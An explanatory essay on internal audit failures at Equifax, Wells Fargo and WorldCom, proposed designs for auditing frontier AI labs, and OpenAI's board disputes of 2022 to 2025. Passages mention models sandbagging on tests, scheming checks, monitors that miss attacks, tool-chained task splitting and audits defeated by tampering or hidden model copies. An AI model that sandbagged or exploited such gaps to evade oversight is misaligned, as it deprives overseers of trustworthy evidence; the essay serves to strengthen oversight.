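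The Senate report *How Equifax Neglected Cybersecurity and Suffered a Devastating Data Breach* (2019) describes a 2015 internal audit of how the company patched known security flaws in its software. The auditors found a backlog of more than 8,500 unpatched vulnerabilities, including more than 1,000 on systems that people outside the company could reach.

The auditors also found out why the backlog existed. Equifax's patching policy set deadlines, but it relied on an "honor system" in which nobody checked that staff had installed the patches. Equifax also had no complete inventory of its systems, so it couldn't know which ones needed a given patch.

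In March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building websites, disclosed a critical flaw in it. Equifax's security staff emailed more than 400 people and told them to patch any affected system within 48 hours. The developer who knew that Equifax used Struts wasn't on the list, and his manager, who was, didn't pass the message on. A scan for the flaw missed a vulnerable website where customers disputed errors in their credit records, and intruders got in through that site in May. With a complete inventory of Equifax's systems, the security team would have known where to look. If it had checked whether staff had installed the patch, it would have had another chance to find the unpatched website.

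Equifax had not fixed several of the weaknesses from 2015, and the Senate report found no further audit of patching before the breach. The former chief information officer told the investigators that patching was the job of people six levels below him. *The Equifax Data Breach* (2018), the House committee's report, adds that the security and information technology staff worked under different executives, which left it unclear who had to act. An audit finding that needs two departments to cooperate can stay open for a long time if each waits for the other to start.

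A follow-up audit in 2016 would have forced somebody to tell the board that the inventory was still incomplete. The board could then have paid for the work or knowingly accepted the risk. The audit still might not have prevented the theft, because the Struts flaw was unknown in 2015 and even a company with a good patching system can miss one website.

### Wells Fargo: what a chief auditor should have noticed

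To meet aggressive sales targets, employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. By the time the scandal became public in September 2016, the bank had fired about 5,300 people over five years for such misconduct.

Wells Fargo's audit department knew about the improper sales. A report that the bank's independent directors published in April 2017 found that the auditors had reviewed how the bank detected and investigated these sales, and had generally judged the controls effective. They had not tried to determine why so many employees were cheating. If an auditor reviews 50 cases of misconduct and finds that the bank investigated each one and fired the culprit, the control works. The same 50 cases may also be evidence that the sales targets are impossible to meet honestly, but the auditor will only discover this by asking about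 the targets.

In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, brought charges against Wells Fargo's former chief auditor, David Julian, and his deputy, Paul McLinko. It accused Julian of failing to plan and manage audits that would have detected and documented the misconduct, and of failing to escalate the problem. An administrative law judge within the agency found against both men. According to Inman's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive* (2025), the acting comptroller, Michael Hsu, affirmed the rulings on 14 January 2025. The fines were $7 million for Julian and $1.5 million for McLinko.

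On the same day, Hsu ruled against Claudia Russ Anderson, a former risk executive. The OCC (2025) said she had repeatedly downplayed the misconduct and given its examiners false or incomplete information. This accusation was more serious than the main one against Julian, which was about audits he should have carried out.

In American Banker's interview *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, Julian defended himself partly by saying that he had made a 2018 statement "with the benefit of hindsight". He also said the bank had kept him on paid leave for about a year because its leaders saw him as part of the solution to the scandal. By his account, the leave ended when Charlie Scharf became chief executive in October 2019 and decided Julian should retire.

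The argument about hindsight has some force. The OCC admitted in a 2017 review that its examiners had missed opportunities to act, including after they learned in 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives. If the warning signs were obvious, the regulator should have acted on them too. But a chief auditor is inside the bank all year and has a much larger staff there than the regulator does. Thousands of dismissals for similar misconduct seem to call for an audit of the cause, whether or not anyone could have known the full scale of the problem.

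On 25 April 2025, the OCC (2025) announced settlements that ended the proceedings and both men's appeals, so no appeals court will settle the question in this case. Julian agreed to pay $100,000 and McLinko $50,000, together less than 2% of the original fines. Each accepted a personal order to cease and desist, and neither admitted wrongdoing, as Inman notes. By then, the OCC had new leadership. It later reduced Russ Anderson's penalty from $10 million to nothing, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*. The rulings against Julian suggest that a regulator may hold a chief auditor personally responsible for a problem he should have investigated, though the settlements suggest that the eventual penalty may be small.

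The failure at Wells Fargo is hard to classify. The auditors saw many individual cases, but arguably failed to see the pattern. If Julian did recognise it, he failed to report it forcefully enough. Auditors who miss a pattern need a different audit plan, while those who see it and keep quiet need protection or stronger incentives to speak.

### How often executives lean on auditors

Scandals come to light because something went badly wrong, so we can't infer from them how common pressure on auditors is. *The Politics of Internal Auditing* (Miller and Rittenberg, 2015) surveyed nearly 500 chief audit executives in North America. Of these, 55% said someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important audit finding, and 49% said someone had directed them not to audit a high-risk area. Nearly a third had been told to audit a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate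 or retaliate against somebody.

The 55% covers whole careers, so the proportion in any one year must be lower. People who had experienced pressure may also have been more likely to answer a survey about politics. A request to modify a finding can be legitimate, for instance when the auditor has made a factual mistake. The 55% could also understate the pressure, because some respondents may have been reluctant to admit they had been asked, and the survey could not count findings that auditors softened before anyone asked.

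Telling internal auditors to stay away from a high-risk area may do more harm than telling them to change a finding, because the board then has no finding to ask about. WorldCom's managers rarely needed to suppress a report on line costs because the audit was repeatedly postponed.

### Whether reporting to the board helps

If pressure comes from executives, the obvious remedy is to have auditors report to the board. The evidence for this is mixed.

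Abbott, Parker and Peters surveyed chief internal auditors at large American companies for *Serving Two Masters* (2010). Internal auditors spent a larger share of their budget on testing internal controls where the audit committee had more authority over internal audit than management did. This fits WorldCom, where executives had that authority and the auditors looked for savings. But a committee that cares about internal controls may both demand more authority and ask for more testing, so its authority need not be the cause.

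Ege (2015) found in *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* that companies with better internal audit functions were less likely to have misconduct by management, even after he controlled for the quality of the board and the outside auditors. His measure of quality combined independence with the auditors' competence, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the reporting line alone.

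An experiment by Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal Audit Reporting Lines, Fraud Risk Decomposition, and Assessments of Fraud Risk*, points the other way. They gave 172 experienced internal auditors a case and varied whether the report would go to management or to the audit committee. Auditors who reported to the committee rated the risk of fraud lower. They saw reporting a high risk directly to the committee as a greater personal threat, presumably because they would still have to work with the executives afterwards.

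The experiment suggests that a reporting line to the board is not enough while executives can still punish the auditor. At WorldCom, the organization chart showed Cooper reporting to the audit committee, but Sullivan and Ebbers decided her bonus. The experiment doesn't show that auditors should report to management, and its hypothetical case can't reproduce a real career.

### What carries over to an AI lab

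Much of what went wrong at these companies could also happen at an AI lab, because it had little to do with accounting or banking. A research director could ask an auditor to wait until after a release, just as Sullivan asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter. An engineer who controls access to the evaluation records could obey a manager's order to keep the auditors out. A lab could accept a finding about untested models and leave it unresolved for two years, as Equifax did with a finding about patches. The board can guard against these failures without understanding the technology by asking which audits have been postponed, which requests for access were refused, and which repairs are overdue.

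Cooper could rely on settled accounting rules, which an auditor at a lab would lack. Sullivan persuaded some of the directors with a theory about matching costs to future revenue, but two accountancy firms could reject it within days because the rules were clear enough and he had no documents. If a lab's auditor said the evaluators hadn't tried hard enough to draw out a model's ability to write attacks on software, and the research director disagreed, there would be no comparable rules for how much effort is enough. Two outside experts might well give the board different answers, and the director could then describe the finding as a difference of scientific opinion.

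Equifax's auditors avoided this difficulty by holding the company to its own deadlines. Auditors at a lab can do the same with its safety framework where the framework is specific. They can count violations of a rule like "test every model before staff use it", but whether the lab has followed "test models adequately" is mostly a matter of judgment.

Bookkeeping also makes some falsehoods visible. WorldCom's operations staff noticed that the company had told investors to expect about $5 billion of capital spending in 2002, but their own budget was $2.4 billion, and someone had to account for the difference. A dangerous test that a lab never ran leaves no such gap in the totals. The nearest equivalent may be computing power. Auditors could add up the computing time used by each known model and compare the sum with what the lab's data centres had supplied. A large remainder could lead them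 to an unlisted model.

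## Proposed designs for internal audit at AI labs

In the article he circulated in 2023 and published in the journal Risk Analysis in 2024, Schuett argued that labs should have internal auditors. A lab that wanted to avoid WorldCom's mistakes would have to decide what its auditors examine, who employs them, how often they check and what they may see. Gomez and colleagues worked through these practical choices in December 2025.

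### The case for having auditors at all

Schuett expects auditors to find risk management that doesn't work, and his main example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. A lab may never test for some ability, so auditors should ask how it picks its tests and what other labs run. Test results may not carry over to ordinary use. The people who build a model often test it too, and they may play down a worrying result because they want to release the model. Auditors could sit in on the discussion of results and challenge them. Most tests also measure only a model's behavior, so a model that deliberately performed badly under test ("sandbagging") would appear safe.

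Some of these problems are much easier to audit than others. Auditors can usually learn from documents and interviews how a lab picks its tests. Detecting sandbagging is a hard research problem, and auditors are unlikely to solve it if the lab's own evaluators can't, but they could at least check that the evaluators had looked for sandbagging.

Auditors could also check whether a lab follows its safety framework. Many frameworks commit the lab to stop work in some circumstances. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies that companies had published by December 2025. A halt would be extremely expensive, so the people who judge whether the safeguards are good enough have a strong reason to say yes. Schuett wants auditors to attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the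 lab's compliance is only a formality.

Boards would benefit from internal audit because labs have given directors real decisions to make. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the board overrule management, and Anthropic's required its board to approve changes to the policy. Schuett cites the OpenAI board's 2023 dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a warning about directors who feel misinformed, but doesn't claim that auditors would have changed the outcome.

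The last benefit Schuett describes is that whistleblowers could report to internal audit. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire her if she says so. She could go to an internal auditor, who doesn't work for the research lead. Schuett admits that this isn't a typical job for internal audit. Auditors who handle complaints also can't give the board independent assurance that the company handles complaints well.

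### What Schuett concedes

Internal auditors slow down model releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found faults in its methods, which could have taken weeks or months more to fix. He argues that rushing is expensive too, citing the $100 billion in market value that Alphabet lost after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. This example is weak evidence for internal audit, because auditors who check risk management might well not have reviewed the demonstration.

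He also concedes that executives can informally capture an audit team, whatever its formal reporting lines, and he wants outside auditors and independent red teams as a complement. The whole benefit depends on the auditors being able and willing to find faults, and few people know both AI and auditing.

Schuett borrows six success factors from a 2008 study of information technology audits by Merhout and Havelka. The audit team needs a method, enough time, support from senior management, quick and honest answers from the people it audits, the resources to keep up when the company reorganises, and a clear scope. He finds problems with all six at AI labs. For example, nobody had developed an audit method for frontier AI, and executives under commercial pressure might hurry the auditors. The need for management's support is also in tension with independence, because an auditor who relies on the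 research director's goodwill for prompt answers has a reason to write a lenient report.

As a further condition, Schuett wants evaluators, red teams and auditors to share terms, threat models and thresholds, and to combine their reports where they can. If the board receives separate reports that each use their own definitions, directors may assume that the reports together cover everything. They might believe that the safety framework works when the company hasn't implemented parts of it. This worry is realistic because in July 2025, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI each told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has experts grade labs on safety, that they had published a framework and were still implementing it. Schuett doesn't expect labs to do all this unprompted, and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary.

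### What to audit

Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. At the model level, auditors check whether tests reveal what a model can really do and whether its filters stop a determined attacker. At the system level, they examine the controls around the model, such as protection of the weights, monitoring of use and response to incidents. At the governance level, they review decisions, including whether the right people made them and had the right information.

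Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need the scarcest experts, can delay a release, and produce findings that go out of date quickly as attackers invent new methods. Governance audits are cheap and their findings last, but a company can have orderly committees and minutes while its technical controls fail. Gomez and colleagues give Equifax as an example.

System-level audits can establish that the lab would notice an attack that got past the filters, but not how often attacks get past them. If monitoring catches 90% of successful attacks, the lab misses one in a month when ten succeed and 1,000 in a month when 10,000 succeed. The audit finding would be the same for both months. The lab needs a model-level audit to know how many attacks succeed, and a governance audit to know whether anybody with authority has seen that figure.

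### Who should do the auditing

A lab can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm to do everything, or combine the two ("co-sourcing").

Auditors employed by the lab work within its existing security, learn how its teams operate, and are still there a year later to check whether the lab fixed the problems they found. But outsiders may not believe them. An outside firm can start quickly and knows how to run an audit, but it has to learn the lab's systems, and the lab has to share sensitive material with people outside its staff. The firm may also hope to sell the lab consulting or software.

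Gomez and colleagues prefer to keep the chief audit executive inside the lab and let that person bring in specialists. The choice needn't be permanent. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

Under co-sourcing, the chief audit executive could be the only auditor who sees the most sensitive evidence, and the outside specialists could work from answers that the executive had checked. METR's review of an Anthropic risk report relied on a similar arrangement. This protects secrets, but the specialists' conclusion is then only as reliable as the answers they receive, so a lab that chose its chief audit executive badly would also weaken the specialists' work.

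### How often to audit

The board needs to decide how often to revise the audit plan and how often to audit each area. Revising the plan takes little beyond the chief audit executive's time. The IIA requires a fresh risk assessment every year, and its guidance recommends a review at least every quarter. Gomez and colleagues show why a year between assessments may be too long. In August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people still closely directed its model. By November, it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

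Audits are expensive, partly because they take time from the teams being audited. Companies usually audit high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that labs release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit of model testing would miss two or three releases between audits.

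One proposal combines regular audits with rapid reviews. Annual audits suit governance and other areas that change slowly. After a serious incident, quarterly or half-yearly audits make sense for a while, to check that the fix has held. For unexpected problems, auditors can complete a rapid review in six to eight weeks, but it gives only limited assurance. That is still roughly half the time between releases, so auditors would have to start as soon as a problem appeared.

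For controls that leave a digital record, auditors can write software that checks continuously. It might compare the list of people approved to use a model with the list of accounts that can open it, and send an alert when they differ. The audited team would no longer have to answer the same request every month. But the software needs checking too, and so might whatever checks it, which Gomez and colleagues call a potential "infinite regress".

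### What auditors may see

Auditors can give reasonable assurance, the normal standard, only if they have enough evidence. Gomez and colleagues propose three ways to provide that evidence without giving every auditor access to everything.

The first design is tiered access. Generalist auditors read policies, governance documents and personnel records on the ordinary company network. Only technical auditors can examine the model weights, red-team logs and results of tests for dangerous abilities. This limits what any one person could leak, but it also divides the information among the auditors, as need-to-know rules divide it among teams, so someone senior has to see both tiers.

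Technical auditors would work in a clean room, which is often a virtual desktop on a separate network. The lab permits only approved connections, turns off the clipboard, external drives and screen capture, and logs what the auditors do. To see the most dangerous material, such as the encryption keys for the weights, an auditor would have to go to a secure room at headquarters. The logs protect the lab, but the audited team could learn from them what the auditors are looking for, so it shouldn't be able to read them during the audit.

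The lab can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they can make. OpenAI did this when it let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini, to look for scheming. A limit on queries makes it harder to copy a model's abilities wholesale, but it can cause auditors to miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 queries, an auditor limited to 1,000 queries has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1000). A 95% chance would require about 30,000 queries.

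### Who can open an unreleased model

Suppose a lab's board asks whether access to an unreleased model is under control. Gomez and colleagues would class this as a system-level audit. The four kinds of information in this example come from their work, but the lab and its figures are invented.

The auditors begin with structural information. Under the access policy, only people approved by the research director may use the model, and the organisation chart shows that the security team grants the permissions. The auditors can tell the board that a rule exists and that no single person both approves access and grants it, but they don't know whether anyone follows the rule.

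The procedural information includes instructions for the security team to remove access when somebody leaves the company. The instructions don't cover people who move to another team, and they exempt accounts used by automated programs. The auditors have found these two design flaws from the instructions alone, but they can't tell whether either flaw has let in anyone who shouldn't have access.

The auditors next gather operational information from interviews, incident records and a walkthrough in which an auditor watches an administrator grant access. One engineer admits that his team shared a login before a deadline. The auditors then know that at least one team broke the rule, but not how often this happens, because other teams may have done the same and kept quiet.

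Finally, the auditors get technical information in a two-day clean-room session. They compare the list of 60 approved people with the access system, where 85 accounts can open the model. Of the 25 extra accounts, 14 belong to people who changed teams, eight are automated and three have no explanation. According to the usage logs, 11 of the 25 opened the model in the past month. The auditors also ask an employee without approval to try to open the model, and he fails.

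The auditors can now tell the board how many accounts break the rule and which of those accounts people used. But they can't tell who used a shared login, and they would miss a copy of the model stored under another name on a system that keeps no logs. The access records also don't show what the approved users did with the model.

If the security team refused to share the permissions list, the auditors could offer only limited assurance and would have to explain why. They might report that the approval procedure has two flaws, and that they have no opinion on who can open the model because they asked for the permissions list and did not get it. The board could then order the security team to hand over the list.

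A lab may have good reason to keep almost everyone away from its model weights, but that reason doesn't justify withholding a list of accounts from the auditors, who never needed the weights.

### The case for putting outside auditors first

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent organisations use non-public information to check labs' claims about safety and security, and publish at least a summary. It says in a footnote that internal audit on its own is not independent enough to provide credible assurance.

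This is partly a disagreement about whom the assurance is for. An internal auditor can be independent of the executives and satisfy a board, but customers, insurers and governments may distrust the board too, and they don't normally see its audit reports. Directors who are as eager for a release as the chief executive could ignore a bad finding, and an outside report makes that harder to hide. However, several of the paper's many authors work at organisations that test AI models or certify products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they may have an interest in more outside auditing.

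Outsiders also had much less access than an audit charter provides for. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in July 2025 that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had to its latest model before release was more than two weeks. Judging by the answer options, it was not more than three. Evaluators could test a version without the usual refusals, but OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, the documents that labs publish with a new model.

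Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and some company documents | Practice that differs from the documents; undisclosed models | $300,000–600,000 |
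| 2, moderate | Months | More of the systems' inner workings, decision records, and staff from several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and any process or decision they choose | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

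They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They thought that with heavy investment, level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but they were uncertain about both dates.

The IIA expects an internal auditor's charter to grant from the start the right to examine any process or decision, which outsiders would get only at level 3. But internal auditors can't reach level 3 by themselves, because it also requires several outside auditors paid by someone other than the lab.

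### Why auditing one component misleads

Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor can correctly assess what they examined but still draw the wrong conclusion about the company. They call this an abstraction error and describe four forms.

An auditor may examine the lab's best-known model and miss a riskier one, such as a research version with wider permissions ("portfolio blindness"). The lab may also change the system around a model after the audit, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool, and the audit's finding may then no longer hold ("configuration drift").

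A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model might refuse a harmful request in a chat, yet carry it out in small steps when a larger program has it use several tools in turn. Conversely, strong controls can keep a dangerous model fairly safe. Lastly, a lab may protect its public product well but its training systems badly. A thief who stole the weights from those systems could run the model without the product's safeguards.

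In the access example above, the auditors could truthfully report that the model had only 25 improper accounts while an unlisted copy was open to the whole company. Internal auditors can probably avoid this mistake more easily than outside auditors, since they can spend months learning which models exist. But they could still make it if their annual plan treats each audit as a separate project. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to lapse when those conditions change. Internal auditors could adopt this rule without waiting for outsiders.

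The two papers also treat refusals differently. If a lab withholds evidence without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say auditors should make "adverse inferences", in effect counting the refusal against the lab. Gomez and colleagues ask internal auditors only to limit their conclusion and explain why. The milder rule makes some sense inside a company, where the board can order staff to cooperate. An outside auditor has no such help, and a lab that lost nothing by refusing would have little reason to open its records.

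### Objections and replies

Each of these plans needs people who understand both AI and auditing. Schuett would train some auditors in AI and some AI specialists in auditing, and Gomez and colleagues would hire specialists for particular audits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations combine their staff under a lead auditor. None of this would add many qualified people in the short run. If the twelve companies in METR's comparison each wanted five experts, they would need 60 people, and many of the obvious candidates already work in safety teams that can hardly spare them. A lab could begin with work that ordinary technology auditors can do without being able to judge a biological weapons evaluation, such as checking permissions, log retention and incident response.

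Auditors hired from the safety teams could end up checking their own earlier work. The cooling-off period that Gomez and colleagues want would prevent this in principle, but in a small team it could leave nobody competent to audit model testing for a year. Brundage and colleagues face a similar shortage and would let recent lab employees work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor who has no stake in the company. An internal audit team could similarly have a former evaluator explain how a test works while somebody else decides whether it was adequate. The former evaluator may still miss the same problems as her old colleagues, so the most important tests probably need an outside reviewer as well.

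How much friction an audit causes depends on its timing. An audit of permissions can happen at any time without delaying a release. An audit of dangerous-capability tests is most useful just before a release, when it is also most disruptive. A lab that postpones this audit until after the release avoids the delay but may learn about a faulty test while the public is using the model. A board could reasonably accept a later audit for a minor update and insist on one before release for a model with new abilities. The board should make that choice itself, because executives who are allowed to postpone audits can postpone the same one every year, as happened with the audit of line costs at WorldCom.

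False comfort is harder to deal with. Schuett writes that the first lab with internal audit would get most of the publicity benefit, and he mentions a concern from research on outside audits that a company may gain more from appearing to be audited than from the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public thinks an audit rules out fraud and auditors promise much less. Stating the scope and level of assurance in the report helps a careful reader, but it won't help much if the lab says in its press release only that it has auditors. A board can protect itself better by asking for a list of the serious risks that nobody audited that year.

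### Which labs have internal audit

Outsiders can't tell from a general promise of oversight whether a lab has internal audit. Schuett wrote that labs did not seem to have it, referring to the public record up to 2024. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance on whether labs complied with their safety frameworks. That finding covers more than internal audit, and it doesn't prove that no lab had auditors.

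METR's comparison lists an accountability element in all twelve safety frameworks: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. It defines this element as intentions to set up "both internal and external oversight mechanisms". A safety committee or an outside evaluator could meet that description, so the count doesn't show how many of the companies use internal audit. Stated intentions also don't show that a team exists, and companies revise these documents.

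Several of the twelve developers belong to large listed companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. Internal audit is standard in such companies, so they presumably have internal auditors, but those auditors may work only on areas such as accounts, data centres and privacy and never review a dangerous-capability test.

The survey answers don't show whether the labs have internal auditors. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI described their frameworks to the Future of Life Institute as "Published & Implementation in progress", but they were rating their own progress, and their answers don't show who had checked it. The questionnaire sent to Anthropic, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), offers "Board/Audit Committee" as one possible overseer of whistleblowing. But a company's audit committee may deal only with outside accountants, so choosing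 that option would not show that the company had internal auditors.

A lab could clear up most of this without revealing any findings by publishing its audit charter, the name of its chief audit executive and the number of audits of AI risk its auditors completed that year.

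## What OpenAI's executives told its board, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's board was supposed to run that business for the benefit of humanity rather than investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Schuett saw no sign of internal audit at the frontier labs, so in 2022 and 2023 OpenAI's directors apparently knew only what executives told them and what other employees were willing to tell them.

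On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, the company agreed to take him back. Much of the detailed evidence about what he told the directors comes from Musk v. OpenAI, in which Elon Musk, an early funder, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. According to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), the jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he planned to appeal. The jury was deciding Musk's claims, so its verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the board.

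### ChatGPT and the safety reviews

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, she also said that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked.

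Toner repeated the ChatGPT story under oath, in a video deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. Lopatto (2026) reported in The Verge that Toner had not been surprised at the time, because she was used to the board not being well informed. She had concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

Two other former directors gave similar testimony. Tasha McCauley said Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Shivon Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. All three had some reason to criticise Altman. Toner and McCauley were defending their decision to fire him, and Zilis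 has four children with Musk and works for one of his companies. But their loyalties differed and their accounts largely agree, so the story is probably true.

It is less clear how serious the omission was. OpenAI treated ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, and outside developers had been able to use its underlying model for months. Executives may have thought the launch too minor to mention. ChatGPT then became hugely popular, which suggests a board shouldn't rely on executives to guess which launches will matter. It could instead give them a written list of events it wants to hear about in advance. An auditor could later compare that list with what the company launched.

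Toner's complaint about safety processes is more serious and harder to check. Checking it would require both a record of what Altman told the directors and the company's records of its safety reviews.

OpenAI had a deployment safety board, an internal group that evaluated risky releases. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman was not truthful about whether a new model needed this group's review, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Her sworn testimony is evidence of what Altman told another executive, but it doesn't by itself show what he told the directors.

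Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Molo asked Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofit governance, to assume that these claims were true. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct, but because he was answering a hypothetical, his testimony is not evidence that the claims are true.

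An internal auditor could have settled most of this in a few days by reading the rule on which models needed review and comparing release dates with the safety board's records. Judging the quality of the reviews would have been harder. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety, though she thought the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

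### A memo from the chief scientist

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, also gave the other directors evidence before the board dismissed Altman. According to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*, he testified at the trial that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying".

The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025, shows how this evidence reached the board. Sutskever had discussed the subject with the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. D'Angelo, or perhaps all three, then asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He sent the resulting 52-page memo to them rather than the full board. On its first page, he accused Altman of lying to his executives, undermining them and setting them against one another.

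The memo served partly as an audit report but lacked the usual safeguards. An internal auditor would normally show a finding to the managers concerned and record their reply before the board acted on it. Sutskever was accusing a colleague, Altman, and the directors saw evidence that Sutskever had selected. They would also have struggled to check his claims without alerting Altman, who ran the company that owned the records. An audit team with its own access to those records could have tested some of the claims without arousing suspicion.

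### What the WilmerHale review found

In December 2023, after the decision to rehire Altman, a special committee of OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024.

WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it fired Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to address their concerns. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors.

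This account is compatible with Toner's, because a director can think a product is safe enough and still distrust what the chief executive tells her about safety reviews. Former directors also described a loss of trust. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports their testimony that they removed Altman for a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight".

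The summary doesn't explain why the directors lost trust in Altman, and it gives no finding on whether his statements to them were accurate. OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders can't tell whether WilmerHale compared those statements with the company's records or, if it did, what it found.

The company answered Toner's podcast by saying it was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues". At the trial, Altman said he believed he was trustworthy and that he typically told the truth, though he had told the occasional lie. According to the Daily Journal, he also doubted that a lack of candour was the board's full reason for firing him, and noted that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning.

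The invitation to return is weak evidence that the directors trusted Altman. Murati supported his return, while accusing him of being untruthful, because she believed OpenAI was at risk of falling apart. The directors could have invited him back for the same reason.

### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

The board did hear about a security breach that the public did not. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024, relying on two anonymous sources, in an article that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

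Executives told staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. OpenAI's spokesperson later confirmed the anonymous sources' account that the company had told the board. The directors presumably had to take the executives' word about who the hacker was and how much damage the hack had done.

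After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, sent the directors a memo arguing that the company wasn't doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that the company had dismissed him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information.

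On a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said OpenAI's human resources department gave him a formal warning after he took his concerns to the board, and that executives were very unhappy he had done so. He said the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He denied that it was sensitive, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. NDTV quoted him as saying the company told him explicitly that the security memo was "a major reason" for his dismissal. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, he had also refused to sign a letter from employees demanding that the old board resign. Thezvi warned readers that this was only one side of the story.

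OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said the company appreciated Aschenbrenner's concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his description of the company's security, and said it had dealt with the breach and told the board before he joined.

Both sides agree that OpenAI objected to his sharing the document, but they disagree about whether the memo also counted against him. Sharing the document may have been a breach of the rules that executives would have overlooked if he hadn't gone to the board. An investigator could test this by checking how OpenAI had treated other employees who shared similar documents, but no such comparison is public.

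Bourgeois's statement covers the dismissal but not the formal warning. If Aschenbrenner is right about the warning, it could have discouraged his colleagues from writing to the directors even if the company had never fired him. His job also didn't entitle him to report to the board. A chief audit executive who sent the directors the same memo would have been doing her job, and under the IIA's Standards her removal would have needed the board's approval.

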